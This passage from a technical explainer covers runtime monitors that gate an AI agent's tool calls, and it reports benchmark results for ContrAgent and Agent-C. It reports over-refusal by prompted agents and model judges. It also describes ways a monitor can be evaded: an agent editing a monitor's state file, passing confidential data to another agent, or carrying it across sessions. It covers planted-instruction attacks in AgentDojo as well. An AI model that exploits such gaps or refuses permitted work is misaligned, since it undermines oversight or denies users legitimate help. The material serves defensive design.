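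This saving mainly helps with proofs done before the system runs, because the automaton is nondeterministic. A live checker has to make the automaton deterministic or track which states it could be in, which can take one bit per state. For the rule about codes, any live checker must store which of the 2^*m* codes have appeared.

A developer who keeps the log can instead use Kupferman and Vardi's test of whether a history is informative, which takes time proportional to the length of the history times the length of the formula. But the test works backwards from the last event, so a live checker would have to start again after every new event.

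### Formulas about the past

Roşu proves that the safety properties are exactly those of the form "always *P*", where *P* is a condition on the history so far. Past-time temporal logic expresses such conditions with operators like "previously" and "since". "*p* since *q*" means that *q* was true at some event up to now and *p* has been true at every event after it. The running example becomes:

> Always, if *s*, then not ((not *a*) since *r*).

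The part in the outer brackets is the flag, written as a formula.

Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, turn past-time formulas into monitors that look only one step back. To update "*p* since *q*", the monitor needs the current values of *p* and *q* and the previous value of the whole expression, which counts as false at the start:

> new value = *q*, or (*p* and old value)

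For the flag, this becomes "*r*, or (not *a* and old value)". The table applies it to the history *r o a s r s*, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

| Event | Old value | New value | Reason | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 0 | 1 | a read makes it true | met |
| *o* | 1 | 1 | no approval, so it stays true | met |
| *a* | 1 | 0 | an approval makes it false | met |
| *s* | 0 | 0 | no read, so it stays false | met |
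| *r* | 0 | 1 | a read makes it true | met |
| *s* | 1 | 1 | no approval, so it stays true | broken |

Havelund and Roşu also offer an interval operator, which they often found more intuitive. "[*r*, *a*)" means that a read has occurred and no approval has come since, and its update rule is "not *a*, and (*r* or old value)". It agrees with the "since" version as long as no event is both a read and an approval. If an event were both, the "since" version would raise the flag and the interval version would lower it.

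Havelund and Roşu's basic method stores the current and previous value of every subformula (every part of the formula that is itself a formula). One of their examples has nine subformulas, so it takes 18 bits. But the update rules use only three of the previous values, one for each temporal operator, and an optimised monitor keeps just those between events. Roşu later gave a general method that needs memory proportional to the number *k* of temporal operators, and time per event proportional to the length of the formula. He also showed that some formulas require memory proportional to *k*. If *k* unrelated conditions each determine whether a different action is acceptable, the monitor must store whether each condition holds, since any of those actions could come next.

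Storing one bit per temporal operator can take more memory than a rule needs. "No send within 10 steps after a read" can be written with ten nested "previously" operators, which gives ten bits, but a countdown needs only four. "No send exactly 10 steps after a read" also takes ten of these operators, but all ten of its bits are necessary.

Past-time logic can't express the rule about codes compactly either. A formula with *k* temporal operators gives a monitor with at most 2^*k* live states, so this rule needs at least 2^*m* operators, or 1,024 for ten-bit codes. The developer notices how large the rule is while writing the formula, rather than when a tool tries to build the monitor.

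Regular expressions, the patterns that many programs use to search text, can require much more memory if they include complement, which means "anything that doesn't match this pattern". Roşu constructs expressions of length proportional to *n*³ that describe a rule about sets nested *n* levels deep (sets of sets of sets, and so on). The run lists one nested set and later another, which must be included in the first. Any of these sets could come second, so the monitor must be in a different state for every possible first set. The number of bits it needs is a tower of powers of two whose height grows with *n*.

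| How the developer writes the rule | Live states at worst | Bits at worst |
|---|---|---|
| nondeterministic automaton with *n* states | 2^O(*n*) | O(*n*) |
| future-time formula of length *n* | 2^(2^O(*n*)) | 2^O(*n*) |
| past-time formula with *k* temporal operators | 2^*k* | *k* |
| regular expression with complement | a tower of powers | a tower of powers |

### Rewriting the formula after each event

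A checker can also use a future-time formula without first building its automaton. In Roşu and Havelund's *Rewriting-based Techniques for Runtime Verification*, the monitor's state is a formula. After each event, the monitor rewrites this formula into the requirement that the rest of the run must meet.

For the running example, let *R* stand for "after any read, no send until an approval", where the approval need not ever come.

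| Event | Requirement on the rest of the run |
|---|---|
| start | *R* |
| *o* | *R* |
| *r* | no send until an approval, and *R* |
| *r* | no send until an approval, and *R* |
| *a* | *R* |
| *r* | no send until an approval, and *R* |
| *s* | false |

Each entry on the right is a residual written as a formula. The second read adds another copy of "no send until an approval", which the monitor must detect and remove, or the formula would grow with every read. With duplicates removed, only two formulas other than "false" can occur, and they are the two live states.

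Rewriting helps when the full automaton is huge but a typical run visits few of its states. If the monitor also caches each result, it builds the automaton as it goes, adding only the transitions that runs use. Roşu and Havelund report that caching made their program almost ten times faster. The formula can still become exponentially longer than the original, and they show that in some cases no method can avoid this. The rule about codes is such a case, because the formula has to record which codes have appeared. *Efficient monitoring of safety properties* applies rewriting to past-time formulas as well.

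Rewriting can fail to detect that two differently written formulas mean the same thing. The monitor may then keep more states than there are residuals, which only wastes memory. It may also fail to detect that the remaining requirement is impossible. Roşu and Havelund's example is a formula that requires *A* to be both true and false two steps later. No continuation can satisfy it, but simple rewriting detects this only after two more events.

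A gate can't tolerate such a delay in reporting violations. To prevent it, the monitor can check after every event whether any continuation still satisfies the formula, but Roşu and Havelund say this check takes a great deal of computation. They therefore also give a method that does this work in advance and generates an automaton with the fewest possible states. The automaton reports every violation immediately, but for large formulas it may be too big.

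## Keeping the memory small

Rules that name particular files, payees, amounts or times are hard to write as plain finite automata. For example, a rule might let an agent cancel a reservation only after looking it up. With 100 reservations, the automaton needs 2¹⁰⁰ live states, one for each set of reservations the agent may have looked up, and each additional reservation doubles that number. A program can instead store the values and update them with a few fixed instructions.

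Stored values can still pile up over a long run, so the checker must be able to delete them. By the theorem in the previous section, deletion is exact if and only if any histories it makes indistinguishable permit the same continuations.

### One monitor per object

When each of 20 files needs its own approval, the 20 flags from the previous section are equivalent to 20 copies of the two-state monitor, one per file.

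The checker can create each file's copy when the agent first reads the file and delete it when the copy returns to "clean". This doesn't change the checker's results, because an approved file permits the same continuations as a file that the agent has never read. If the agent has read 1,000 files and the user has approved 997 of them, the checker stores only three names.

The reservation rule saves less memory. A look-up moves a copy from "not looked up" to "looked up", and no later event moves it back. If the checker deleted the copy, it would refuse a cancellation that the rule allows. The list therefore grows with every new reservation the agent looks up. The checker can delete an entry once the agent has cancelled the reservation, provided the booking system never reuses its number.

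*Safety Alternating Automata on Data Words* (Lazić, 2008) studies automata of this kind in which each copy has a register that stores one value for comparison with later ones. One example amounts to the rule that an agent must not charge a customer if the price list has changed since any earlier quote to that customer. At every quote, the automaton starts a copy that stores the customer's name and waits for a price change, then for a charge to the same customer.

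This works because every violation begins with an event that names the customer. It fails for a rule such as "pay only payees whom the user has approved", because a payment to an unknown payee has no copy that could reject it. Lazić notes that the forward-looking logic that goes with these one-register automata can't express "every *b* is preceded by an *a* with the same value". A live checker can handle such a rule simply by treating any value without a copy as being in the starting state, which here means "not approved".

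Rules about data are harder to analyse in advance than to check on a single run. Lazić showed that for safety formulas with one register, deciding whether any run can satisfy the formula may take exponential space. With a second register, no program can always decide this question.

### Tables of values

Some rules link several objects. Suppose each approval names a file and a recipient, and lasts until the agent next reads that file. With one copy per pair, a single read would have to update that file's copy for every recipient. Keeping a table of approved pairs is easier.

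First-order past-time logic can express such rules. It adds "for every" and "there is" to the past-time operators from the previous section. Here the rule is:

> Always, for every file *f* and recipient *p*, if the agent sends *f* to *p*, then (no read of *f*) since (approval of *f* for *p*).

The update for "since" now applies to each row of the table:

> new table = pairs approved now, plus old pairs whose file the agent has not just read

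| Event | Approved pairs afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| read the price list and the personnel file | none | |
| approve the price list for Ann | (price list, Ann) | |
| send the price list to Ann | (price list, Ann) | allow |
| send the personnel file to Ann | (price list, Ann) | refuse |
| read the price list again | none | |
| send the price list to Ann | none | refuse |

MonPoly, the monitor that Kekatos and colleagues ran on agent records, evaluates formulas like this one. It takes a sequence of timestamped sets of finite tables and processes the sets one at a time (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017, *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*). Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, who developed the method, designed their monitor to discard any information it doesn't need now or later.

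The memory that remains depends on the data. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) proved that, under an additional restriction, this memory grows at most polynomially with the number of values that have appeared so far. For example, with 50 files and 10 recipients, the table above never has more than 500 rows, however long the agent works. But the table can grow without limit if the agent keeps finding new files and recipients.

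Kekatos and colleagues used stored values to keep the attack chains in STAC separate. Each event in their log carried its chain's number, and the rule required an approval with the same number. In chain 395, the agent called a tool to confirm a deletion before deleting, so MonPoly reported no violation. MonPoly did report one in chain 0, where the agent exported data without approval.

DejaVu, by Havelund and colleagues, also checks first-order past-time formulas. It uses binary decision diagrams, graphs that can represent large sets compactly by sharing their common parts. Kekatos and colleagues used DejaVu only for rules without time limits, because time limits require an extended version.

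### Counters

If a rule depends on an amount, the checker can often store a running total instead of the individual events. Suppose an agent may spend at most €500 in a session. After payments of €100 and €200, it may spend another €200, just as it could after a single payment of €300. The checker can add each payment to the total and discard the individual amounts. If the rule also limits spending per payee, the checker needs a total for each payee, which it can store as an extra column in a table.

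A counter can stop rising once higher values make no difference. For example, if an export needs at least two approvals, the checker can stop counting at two.

The drinks machine, which must never dispense more drinks than it has taken coins, has no point at which its counter can safely stop. Suppose a developer stops the counter at 1,000, and the machine takes 1,005 coins before it dispenses anything. If each drink lowers the counter by one, the checker allows 1,000 drinks and refuses the last five, although customers have paid for them. If the developer instead reads 1,000 as "1,000 or more" and leaves the counter there after each drink, the checker never refuses a drink again, even when the machine has dispensed more drinks than it has taken coins.

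### Time windows

A rule with a time limit lets the checker delete entries once they are too old to matter. Kekatos and colleagues tested three such rules on their timestamped logs: the rule about consent within 24 hours, one requiring authorisation within the 8 hours before a command, and one forbidding a third device action within 6 hours. Under the authorisation rule, MonPoly accepted a command 6 hours after authorisation, rejected one after 40 hours, and accepted one 4 hours after a renewed authorisation.

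For the authorisation rule, the checker needs only the time of the latest authorisation, because that authorisation outlasts all earlier ones. For the device rule, it needs the times of the last two actions, and it rejects a new action if the older of the two happened within the past six hours.

Enforcing a limit on the total amount in a time window takes more memory. Suppose an agent may spend at most €500 in any 24 hours, and it pays €300 at 09:00 on Monday and €150 at 15:00. By 10:00 on Tuesday the first payment no longer counts, so the agent may spend another €350. A checker that stores only the total of €450 and the time of the latest payment can't determine how much of the total has expired. To guarantee the limit, it must allow only €50 until 15:00.

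An exact check must store every payment until it is 24 hours old. A developer who wants a fixed amount of memory can instead store one total for each clock hour and treat each payment as if the agent had made it at the end of its hour. Twenty-five totals are enough. This check never permits overspending, but it can count a payment for up to an hour too long.

If a rule has no time limit, an entry's age alone is no reason to delete it. In the running example, the rule forbids sends after an unapproved read, however long ago the read happened. A checker that deleted reads after 30 days would allow a forbidden send.

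### Adding history only where the system needs it

The methods so far use only the rule to reduce memory. If the developer also has a description of the system, it may show that the past matters only at a few points. Gärtner and Jhumka used this idea in *Automating the Addition of Fail-Safe Fault-Tolerance* for programs that must remain safe when a fault makes them jump to an unexpected state.

Their starting point is fusion closure. A specification is fusion closed if the present state alone settles which futures it allows. Formally, let *s* be a state, α and γ two pasts that lead to it, and β and δ two futures that follow it. Then:

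> If α *s* β and γ *s* δ both meet the specification, so do α *s* δ and γ *s* β.

The requirement "*x* is never 1" is fusion closed, but "*x* = 4 only if *x* was 2 earlier" isn't. The runs 0, 3, 2, 4 and 2, 3, 4 both meet the second requirement. Joining the start of the first run to the end of the second run at *x* = 3 gives 0, 3, 4, which violates that requirement.

Gärtner and Jhumka apply this requirement to a program that counts from 0 to 4, with a fault that can make it jump from 1 to 3. A history variable can take five values, so combining it with the five program states gives 25 states. But the history matters only at *x* = 3, which the program can reach either through 2 or through the fault. They call such a state a bad fusion point. Their method splits it into two copies, one for runs through 2 and one for runs with the fault. The program can then omit the step to 4 from the second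 copy, and it has only six states.

In a second example, with five program states and two requirements about the past, the method gives 8 states, while adding two bits gives 20. In the worst case, all *n* states are bad fusion points, and the method adds a number of states proportional to *n*². General history variables can add exponentially many.

These savings are relative to a count of every possible combination of program state and memory. A search that keeps only reachable pairs can save just as much. Suppose the counting program has one flag that records whether *x* has been 2, and a gate that blocks the step to 4 until the flag is set. Only six pairs are then reachable, the same number as with the copied state. In the four-state program from the section on building the checker, only *p2* needs two versions, so the gated program has five reachable pairs out of eight possible combinations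 with the flag.

The method also needs a finite description of the system and its possible faults, and it has to examine every state where two paths meet. It suits a fixed workflow better than a free-running agent. If a developer models the agent as a single state in which every event is always possible, all histories meet in that state, so the checker still needs every distinction the rule makes.

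### Forgetting on purpose

If the exact memory is still too large, the developer can choose a coarser one and accept some errors. A coarser memory is any store that the checker can update using only its present content and the next event. Two histories merge if they leave the same content. Counting only histories that have not yet broken the rule, there are two obvious ways to decide on an action:

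- A **cautious** check refuses the action if at least one of the merged histories requires refusal.
- A **permissive** check refuses the action only if all of them do.

> **Theorem.** If the check can refuse every action that completes a violation, the cautious check catches every violation and the permissive check allows every legitimate action. If the memory merges two histories with different residuals, the cautious check refuses some legitimate action and the permissive check misses some violation.

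The first half holds because the real history is always one of the merged histories. If the real history requires refusal, at least one merged history does, so the cautious check refuses. If the real history permits the action, not all the merged histories require refusal, so the permissive check allows it.

For the second half, suppose *h* and *h′* merge but have different residuals. Some continuation is acceptable after one of them, say *h*, but breaks the rule after *h′*. Let *x* be the event that completes the violation after *h′*, and let *u* be the part of the continuation before *x*. The histories *hu* and *h′u* still merge, because the checker starts from the same content and receives the same events. But the rule allows *x* after *hu* and forbids it after *h′u*.

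The cautious check refuses a legitimate action, either *x* after *hu* or an earlier action in *hu*. The permissive check allows every action in *h′u*, because all of them are legitimate, and then allows *x*, which completes a violation.

The 20-file rule shows both kinds of error. In this example, the agent reads each file at most once, and a file is pending while it waits for approval. One coarser checker stores only the number of pending files instead of the full set, and another stores only whether any files are pending.

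The number doesn't show which files are pending, so after an approval the cautious version stores the highest possible number. This leaves the number unchanged unless all 20 files were pending. The permissive version stores the lowest possible number, so it subtracts one. For the same reason, the cautious version keeps its flag set after an approval, and the permissive version clears its flag.

| History before a send | Right verdict | Cautious number or flag | Permissive number | Permissive flag |
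|---|---|---|---|---|
| no reads | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| read 1, approve 1 | allow | refuse | allow | allow |
| read 1, read 2, approve 1 | refuse | refuse | refuse | allow |
| read 1, approve 2 | refuse | refuse | allow | allow |
| read 1, read 2, approve both | allow | refuse | allow | allow |

Both cautious versions refuse every send after the first read, so the rule becomes Schneider's original policy, in which approvals have no effect.

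The number isn't enough when an approval may concern a file that isn't pending. If the approval screen offers only pending files, every approval lowers the number by exactly one, which is enough for an exact check. The flag isn't enough even with this screen, because approving one file doesn't show whether others are still pending. The only approval it can use is "release everything read so far".

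A developer can also combine exact and coarse memory. The checker might list up to five pending files and, if a sixth arrives, block all sends until the user releases everything. This check is exact as long as no more than five files are pending, and it never misses a violation.

When storage runs out, the effect of deleting an entry depends on how the check treats a missing one. Deleting rows from the table of approved pairs can block legitimate sends but can't let a forbidden one through, because the check refuses any pair it doesn't find. With a list of pending files, deleting an entry can release a file that nobody approved, because the check allows any file not on the list.

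### What a limited history can enforce

We can also fix the memory first and ask which rules it can enforce exactly, rather than start from a rule and reduce its memory. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) does this for a monitor that stores which events it has allowed so far, but not their order or how many times each occurred. Fong calls this a shallow history.

A shallow history is enough for several established security policies. The Chinese Wall policy, for example, stops a consultant from advising competing companies. The consultant may open a company's file if they have already opened one of that company's files or have opened none of its competitors' files, so the check depends only on the set of files opened so far. Another policy classifies programs by what they do. A program that has opened a network connection counts as a browser and may no longer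 read the user's files.

Schneider's original policy also needs only a shallow history, since one past read forbids every later send. But the running example needs some record of order, because its rule allows a send after *r a* and forbids one after *a r*, although both histories contain the same set of events.

Fong's counterexample is a policy that allows only the sequences *a b c d* and *b a d c* and their prefixes. The monitor stores the same set after *a b* as after *b a*. It must allow *c* after *a b* and *d* after *b a*, so it allows both actions in either case and accepts *a b d c*, which the policy forbids.

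Fong proves in general that if a monitor merges histories and allows whatever at least one of them allows, as the permissive check above does, it accepts every run that the policy accepts and possibly others. He also shows that a memory that makes strictly more distinctions can enforce strictly more policies. Ordered this way, memories range from none at all to the full history.

Two memories can also be incomparable. Stack inspection, a method used in Java, bases its decisions on the calls that are still running and keeps no record of those that have returned. It can therefore enforce "no *b* while *a* is running" but not "no *b* once *a* has ever run". A shallow history can enforce the second policy but not the first, because its stored set doesn't show how calls and returns were nested.

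A monitor can enforce more rules if it can delete events from its set. In the running example, an approval can delete *r*, and the monitor then allows a send exactly when *r* is absent. Deletion thus recovers the part of the event order that this rule needs.

Even a monitor that can delete events from its set can't enforce every safety property. With two kinds of event, there are eight possible sequences of three events but only four possible sets, so at least two sequences must leave the monitor with the same set, whatever it deletes. Fong constructs a policy that permits a different number of further *a*'s after each of these eight sequences. The monitor has to allow the larger number after both sequences that share a set, which is too many for one of them.

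These limits depend on what counts as an event. Fong points out that if every event includes its position in the run, the set of past events contains the entire history, so a shallow history can enforce every safety property. A fair comparison of two memories therefore has to use the same events for both.

Talhi and colleagues introduced bounded-history automata, which limit the length of the stored history instead. These automata can keep the order of events but store at most *k* of them. With *k* = 10, one can enforce "no send exactly 10 steps after a read" by keeping the last ten events. With *k* = 2, one can distinguish *a b* from *b a*, which a shallow history cannot do in Fong's counterexample.

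No value of *k* is enough for the drinks machine, because a store of at most *k* events is still a finite memory. A shallow history also fails on this rule. After coin, coin, drink, the machine may dispense another drink, but after coin, drink, it may not. The shallow history is {coin, drink} in both cases.

Which *k* events the checker keeps also matters. If it keeps only the latest *k*, it fails on the running example for every *k*, because *k* unrelated events after a read push the read out of the store. If it keeps only the latest read or approval, *k* = 1 is enough.

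## Running the check before each action

A monitor becomes a per-step check when the program that executes the agent's tool calls consults it before each call. The monitor doesn't change, but the program has to keep the monitor's state consistent with what the agent has done. Several mistakes that are easy to make can cause the two to differ.

### The enforcement loop

The program stores the monitor's current state *q*, which starts as *q*₀. Whenever the agent proposes an action *x*, the program takes these steps:

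1. Compute the next state *q′* = δ(*q*, *x*), but don't store it yet.
2. If *q′* is "violated", refuse *x*, keep *q* and tell the agent why.
3. Otherwise, execute *x* and commit the new state, which means storing *q′* in place of *q*.

Approvals and other events that the agent doesn't propose skip the test. The program applies δ to them and stores the result.

These steps keep *q* equal to δ\*(*h*), where *h* is the history of what actually happened. They are equal at the start. A refusal changes neither, and executing an action *x* appends it to *h* and moves *q* to δ(*q*, *x*). The program never executes an action that leads to "violated", so *h* can become a bad prefix only through an event that the program can't refuse.

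In Schneider's version, the program halts at step 2 instead of trying something else. He notes that a mechanism that can either halt the program or send a refusal can enforce the same policies as one that can only halt it. A mechanism that could only send refusals would enforce fewer, because under some safety properties a run can reach a point where every possible next step violates the property. A gate for an agent therefore still needs to be able to end the run.

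If several monitors run side by side, the program has to compute all their next states before it commits any of them. Otherwise, one monitor may record an action that another has just blocked.

### Errors that corrupt the state

The simplest mistake is to commit the new state after a refusal. In the running example, suppose the agent reads a confidential file, tries to send a message, gets the user's approval and tries again.

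| Event | Correct state afterwards | Correct verdict | State if the program commits refusals | Resulting verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | tainted | allow | tainted | allow |
| *s* | tainted | refuse | violated | refuse |
| *a* | clean | | violated | |
| *s* | clean | allow | violated | refuse |

No event leads out of "violated", so the faulty program refuses every later action, including harmless ones. Here the mistake only blocks legitimate work, but with other rules it can allow violations. For example, one rule might let an agent cancel a reservation only after looking it up, while a privacy rule blocks the look-up of reservation 47. If the reservation monitor records the blocked look-up anyway, it will later allow the agent to cancel reservation 47. ContrAgent, the monitor in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, avoids this by removing a refused call from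 its record.

A call can also pass the check and then fail. In one example from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, a shop's agent has to identify the customer before it opens an order. If the identification tool returns "user not found" and the monitor counts the call even though it failed, the agent can open an order for someone it hasn't identified. The specification therefore requires an earlier call that succeeded and returned the owner of this order.

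Ignoring every failed call is also wrong, because a bank may carry out a transfer even though the connection drops before its reply arrives. A monitor for "at most two transfers" has to count that transfer. If the program can't tell whether an action took effect, it can keep both possible monitor states, as it would for a hidden event, and refuse any action that leads from either state to "violated".

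Some information arrives only with an action's result, when it may be too late to use it. If a tool reads a file and a label inside shows that the file is confidential, the program can still hold the result and move the monitor to "tainted" before passing the contents to the agent. This approach fails for sending email, because the message has already gone by the time the mail server's reply shows that the recipient was outside the company. ContrAgent checks results before the agent receives them, but withholding a result doesn't undo what the tool did. A check meant to prevent an action needs its information beforehand, for example from the action's arguments. With a refund limit of $42, ContrAgent can refuse a $50 refund because the amount is part of the proposed call.

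Restarting the monitor with each session causes errors when the agent keeps something from the previous one. An agent could read a confidential file on Monday, save a summary in its notes and send the summary on Tuesday. The new monitor starts in the "clean" state and allows the send, although the whole history is *r s*. If the agent keeps no notes, files or messages from earlier sessions, restarting the monitor may be reasonable. Otherwise the developer should store the monitor's state with the agent's notes and load both together. The program should also record each action before executing it, so that after a crash the record shows which action may or may not have happened.

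Parallel agents raise a similar problem. If one agent reads the file and passes the contents to another, which sends them, the first agent's monitor is in "tainted" but the second's stays in "clean", so neither detects a violation. Schneider recommends separate monitors for separate components when all the events a monitor needs occur at one component, but here they occur at two. The developer can give both agents one monitor, or treat any message from an agent in "tainted" as a confidential read by the agent that receives it.

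A shared monitor can still fail if two checks overlap. Suppose two agents may make at most two transfers between them and have made one. If both propose another transfer at once, the program may check each proposal against a count of one and allow both, bringing the total to three. To prevent this, the program has to reserve the new state before it checks the next proposal, even if the first transfer is still in progress. If the program confirms that the transfer failed, it can release the reservation.

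### What the loop takes for granted

One of the three practical assumptions Schneider lists for this kind of enforcement is bounded memory. His automata may have infinitely many states, but a real computer has to store the current state in finite space.

The mechanism must also be able to stop the target, the program it supervises, from producing further events. The limit on waiting time mentioned earlier, which he calls real-time availability, doesn't meet this requirement because a clock tick completes the violation, and halting the target doesn't prevent the tick. If the limit counts the target's execution steps instead of seconds, halting the target also stops the count.

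The last assumption is that nobody tampers with the monitor. The events it receives must be correct and complete, and the target must not be able to change the monitor's state or transition table. A programming agent with shell access could break this condition if the monitor kept its state in a file the agent can edit. The monitor can also be built into the target program. Schneider describes prototypes for Intel x86 code and Java that insert the check into the target's code and keep the monitor's state in variables that only the inserted code can use.

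### Events that the check can see but not prevent

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides all events into controllable ones, which a checker can prevent, and only-observable ones, which it can observe but not prevent. Its examples of only-observable events include clock ticks, failures, and administrative changes such as giving a user a new role.

Two of their policies show why the division matters. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The check can't prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can enforce this policy by blocking logins until enough time has passed. The second requires a delivery within three time units of each request. If three ticks pass after a request without a delivery, the run still complies, but a fourth tick breaks the policy, and the check can't block ticks.

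Basin and colleagues proved that a policy is enforceable if and only if it meets three conditions:

- The empty history complies with the policy.
- A program can always decide whether a finite history still has a compliant continuation.
- Every run that breaks the policy has a bad prefix that ends in a controllable event.

The last condition is easy to test for a monitor with a transition table. The states that the monitor can reach before a violation must have no transition to "violated" on an event that the check can't prevent. If the check can't prevent reads, the running example still passes, because a read only leads to "tainted", but the opposite rule, "no confidential read after a send", would fail. If the developer supplies a nondeterministic automaton, the test can be much harder, and for automata with an unlimited stack no program can always give the answer.

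One policy requires a system that fails to undo its earlier actions in reverse order before it continues, so the monitor needs a stack to remember all of them. The system breaks the policy if it fails again before it has undone them all. A check can enforce this policy if it can prevent failures, but not if it can only observe them.

Refusing the action that would complete a violation may also be too late, because an earlier permitted action may already have made the violation unavoidable. For example, the check may have permitted a request that nobody can fulfil in time.

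### Holding actions back and adding new ones

So far, the check can only let an action through or stop it. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker use the term "truncation automaton" for a monitor that either accepts an action or halts the program. They compare it with an edit automaton, which can also suppress an action or insert one of its own. When the monitor suppresses an action, the program continues as if the action had happened, but the action has no effect outside the program.

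Under one definition, a monitor enforces a property if the actions that take effect always meet the property and the monitor does not change the program's actions when they would have met it anyway. By this definition, truncation automata can enforce exactly the safety properties that allow the empty run and that a program can check on finite histories.

Edit automata can enforce more requirements because they can delay a decision. For example, the earlier rule says that every refund (*f*) must eventually be followed by a confirmation (*c*), and one confirmation covers all refunds before it. An edit automaton can hold back a refund until the agent confirms it, then release everything in the original order.

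| The agent proposes | Actions held back afterwards | Actions that take effect now |
|---|---|---|
| *o* | none | *o* |
| *f* | *f* | none |
| *o* | *f o* | none |
| *c* | none | *f o c* |

If the agent stops before confirming a refund, the refund never takes effect. An ordinary gate could prevent unconfirmed refunds only by refusing every refund.

The method works for any renewal property, as Ligatti and colleagues call it, that allows the empty run and that a program can check on finite histories. An infinite run meets a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of the run's finite beginnings do. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit". The refund rule qualifies because a compliant run keeps returning to moments with no open refund, when the automaton can release the actions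 it has held back.

The rule no longer qualifies if each refund needs its own confirmation. The agent could make refunds 1 and 2, confirm 1, make refund 3, confirm 2, and so on forever. It eventually confirms every refund, but at least one is always unconfirmed, so the automaton would never release anything. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same pattern with resources that a program opens and must later close.

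The extra power also depends on the monitor being able to suppress an action while the program continues as if it had happened. A monitor can't suppress an email until it sees how the program handles the reply, because no reply will come. The refund example fails for the same reason if the bank issues the confirmation only after it has paid. Some actions have a different effect when delayed, and a monitor may be unable to insert an action that needs a secret key it doesn't have. Delay is more practical for work that an agent can first complete in private, such as changes to a copy of a database.

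### ContrAgent

ContrAgent, published in September 2026, applies the enforcement loop to language-model agents. A developer can write the rules by hand or have a language model draft them from a policy document. The model produces a temporal formula with placeholders, and an ordinary program replaces each placeholder with a fixed test, such as whether the agent is calling a certain tool or whether an amount is below a limit. The system translates the formula back into English for a person to review.

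Each rule is a contract that pairs an assumption about what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as correct authorisation data, with a guarantee about what the agent must do in return. Separating the two lets the monitor report whether the agent or its surroundings caused a failure. The assumption and the guarantee each correspond to a finite automaton. Counters stay outside the automata, which receive only the results of tests such as "fewer than three transfers so far". At run time, ContrAgent rewrites the formulas after each event instead of building the full automata, so it may detect a violation later than an exact monitor would.

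After a refusal, the agent receives a message with the reason and, where possible, the missing step, such as "call check_policy first". Before the agent starts, ContrAgent also looks for conflicting contracts.

The researchers tested the live version on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven fields, including banking, healthcare and hotels. They ran 40 tasks in each field with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The procedures permit the customer's goal in some tasks and forbid it in others. The table gives averages over the seven fields.

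| Condition | Success on permitted tasks | Safety on forbidden tasks | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent without the procedures | 91% | 32% | |
| procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The prompted agent and the model judge were safe mainly because they refused too much. Their over-refusal got worse as procedures became more complicated. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent succeeded on 18% of permitted tasks, compared with 100% for ContrAgent. With a weaker model, the prompted agent's safety fell to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's success still fell to 68%, because blocking wrong actions doesn't make an agent better at finding the right ones.

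These results show that a program can apply exact rules more reliably than a model can interpret them. They are weaker evidence of how well ContrAgent would work with an ordinary policy document, because the researchers built the contracts from the benchmark's own tree of constraints. In a separate replay of 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs by many models, the contracts caught about 75%. The researchers attribute the rest to rules that the contracts don't cover. The contracts caught only 54.7% of 95 recorded unsafe runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the 98% in the live test may not carry over to other forbidden tasks.

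The check is fast. On a laptop, the median time per call was 0.10 milliseconds for SOPBench and 0.59 milliseconds for the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench.

For AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions, the researchers replayed existing runs instead of running the agent live. Besides the test on 22 models described earlier, they compared ContrAgent with other defences on GPT-4o, taking the attack rates for those defences from AgentDojo's published results.

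| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Extra time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 47.7% | 72.6% | |
| repeat the user's request in the prompt | 27.8% | 85.5% | longer prompt |
| ContrAgent | 11.1% | 71.8% | 0.16 ms |
| classifier that detects planted instructions | 7.95% | 41.9% | about 50 ms |
| model that filters the available tools | 6.84% | 71.8% | about 500 ms |

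The tool filter let fewer attacks through than ContrAgent here and completed as many tasks, but it was thousands of times slower. As in the test on 22 models, ContrAgent also benefited from the benchmark's reference solutions. Another version took its rules from the recorded attacks and let through only 0.79% of them, but the researchers tested it on those same attacks, so this figure doesn't predict how it would handle new ones. Like the other replays, this one can't show what a live agent would do after being blocked.

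Two of the paper's three authors work at Sponsio Labs, which makes the open-source software that ContrAgent is based on. They therefore have an interest in the results, although they have published their code.

### Agent-C

Agent-C, published in December 2025, checks tool calls as the model generates them. Each call has a fixed format with a tool name and arguments. Once a call is complete, Agent-C looks up any facts the rules need, such as who owns an order. It then adds the call to the record of the run and translates the record and the rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, tests whether some continuation of the run could still meet all the rules.

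If no continuation can make the call allowed, Agent-C discards the call's tokens and has the model generate another, penalizing the rejected version. This requires access to the probabilities of the model's possible next tokens, which companies usually don't provide for their closed models. For those, Agent-C rejects the whole call and prompts the model again. If the model fails too many times, Agent-C records an error message instead of a tool call.

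On retail tasks with the small open model Qwen3-8B, regenerating tokens succeeded more often than prompting again (42.1% versus 36.5%) and used fewer input tokens per agent call (about 4,200 versus about 5,400). Both methods followed the rules in every run.

The researchers tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. A run conforms if it follows all the written rules, and it counts as a success only if it also completes the task.

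| Model and tasks | Runs that conformed, without → with Agent-C | Successful runs, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

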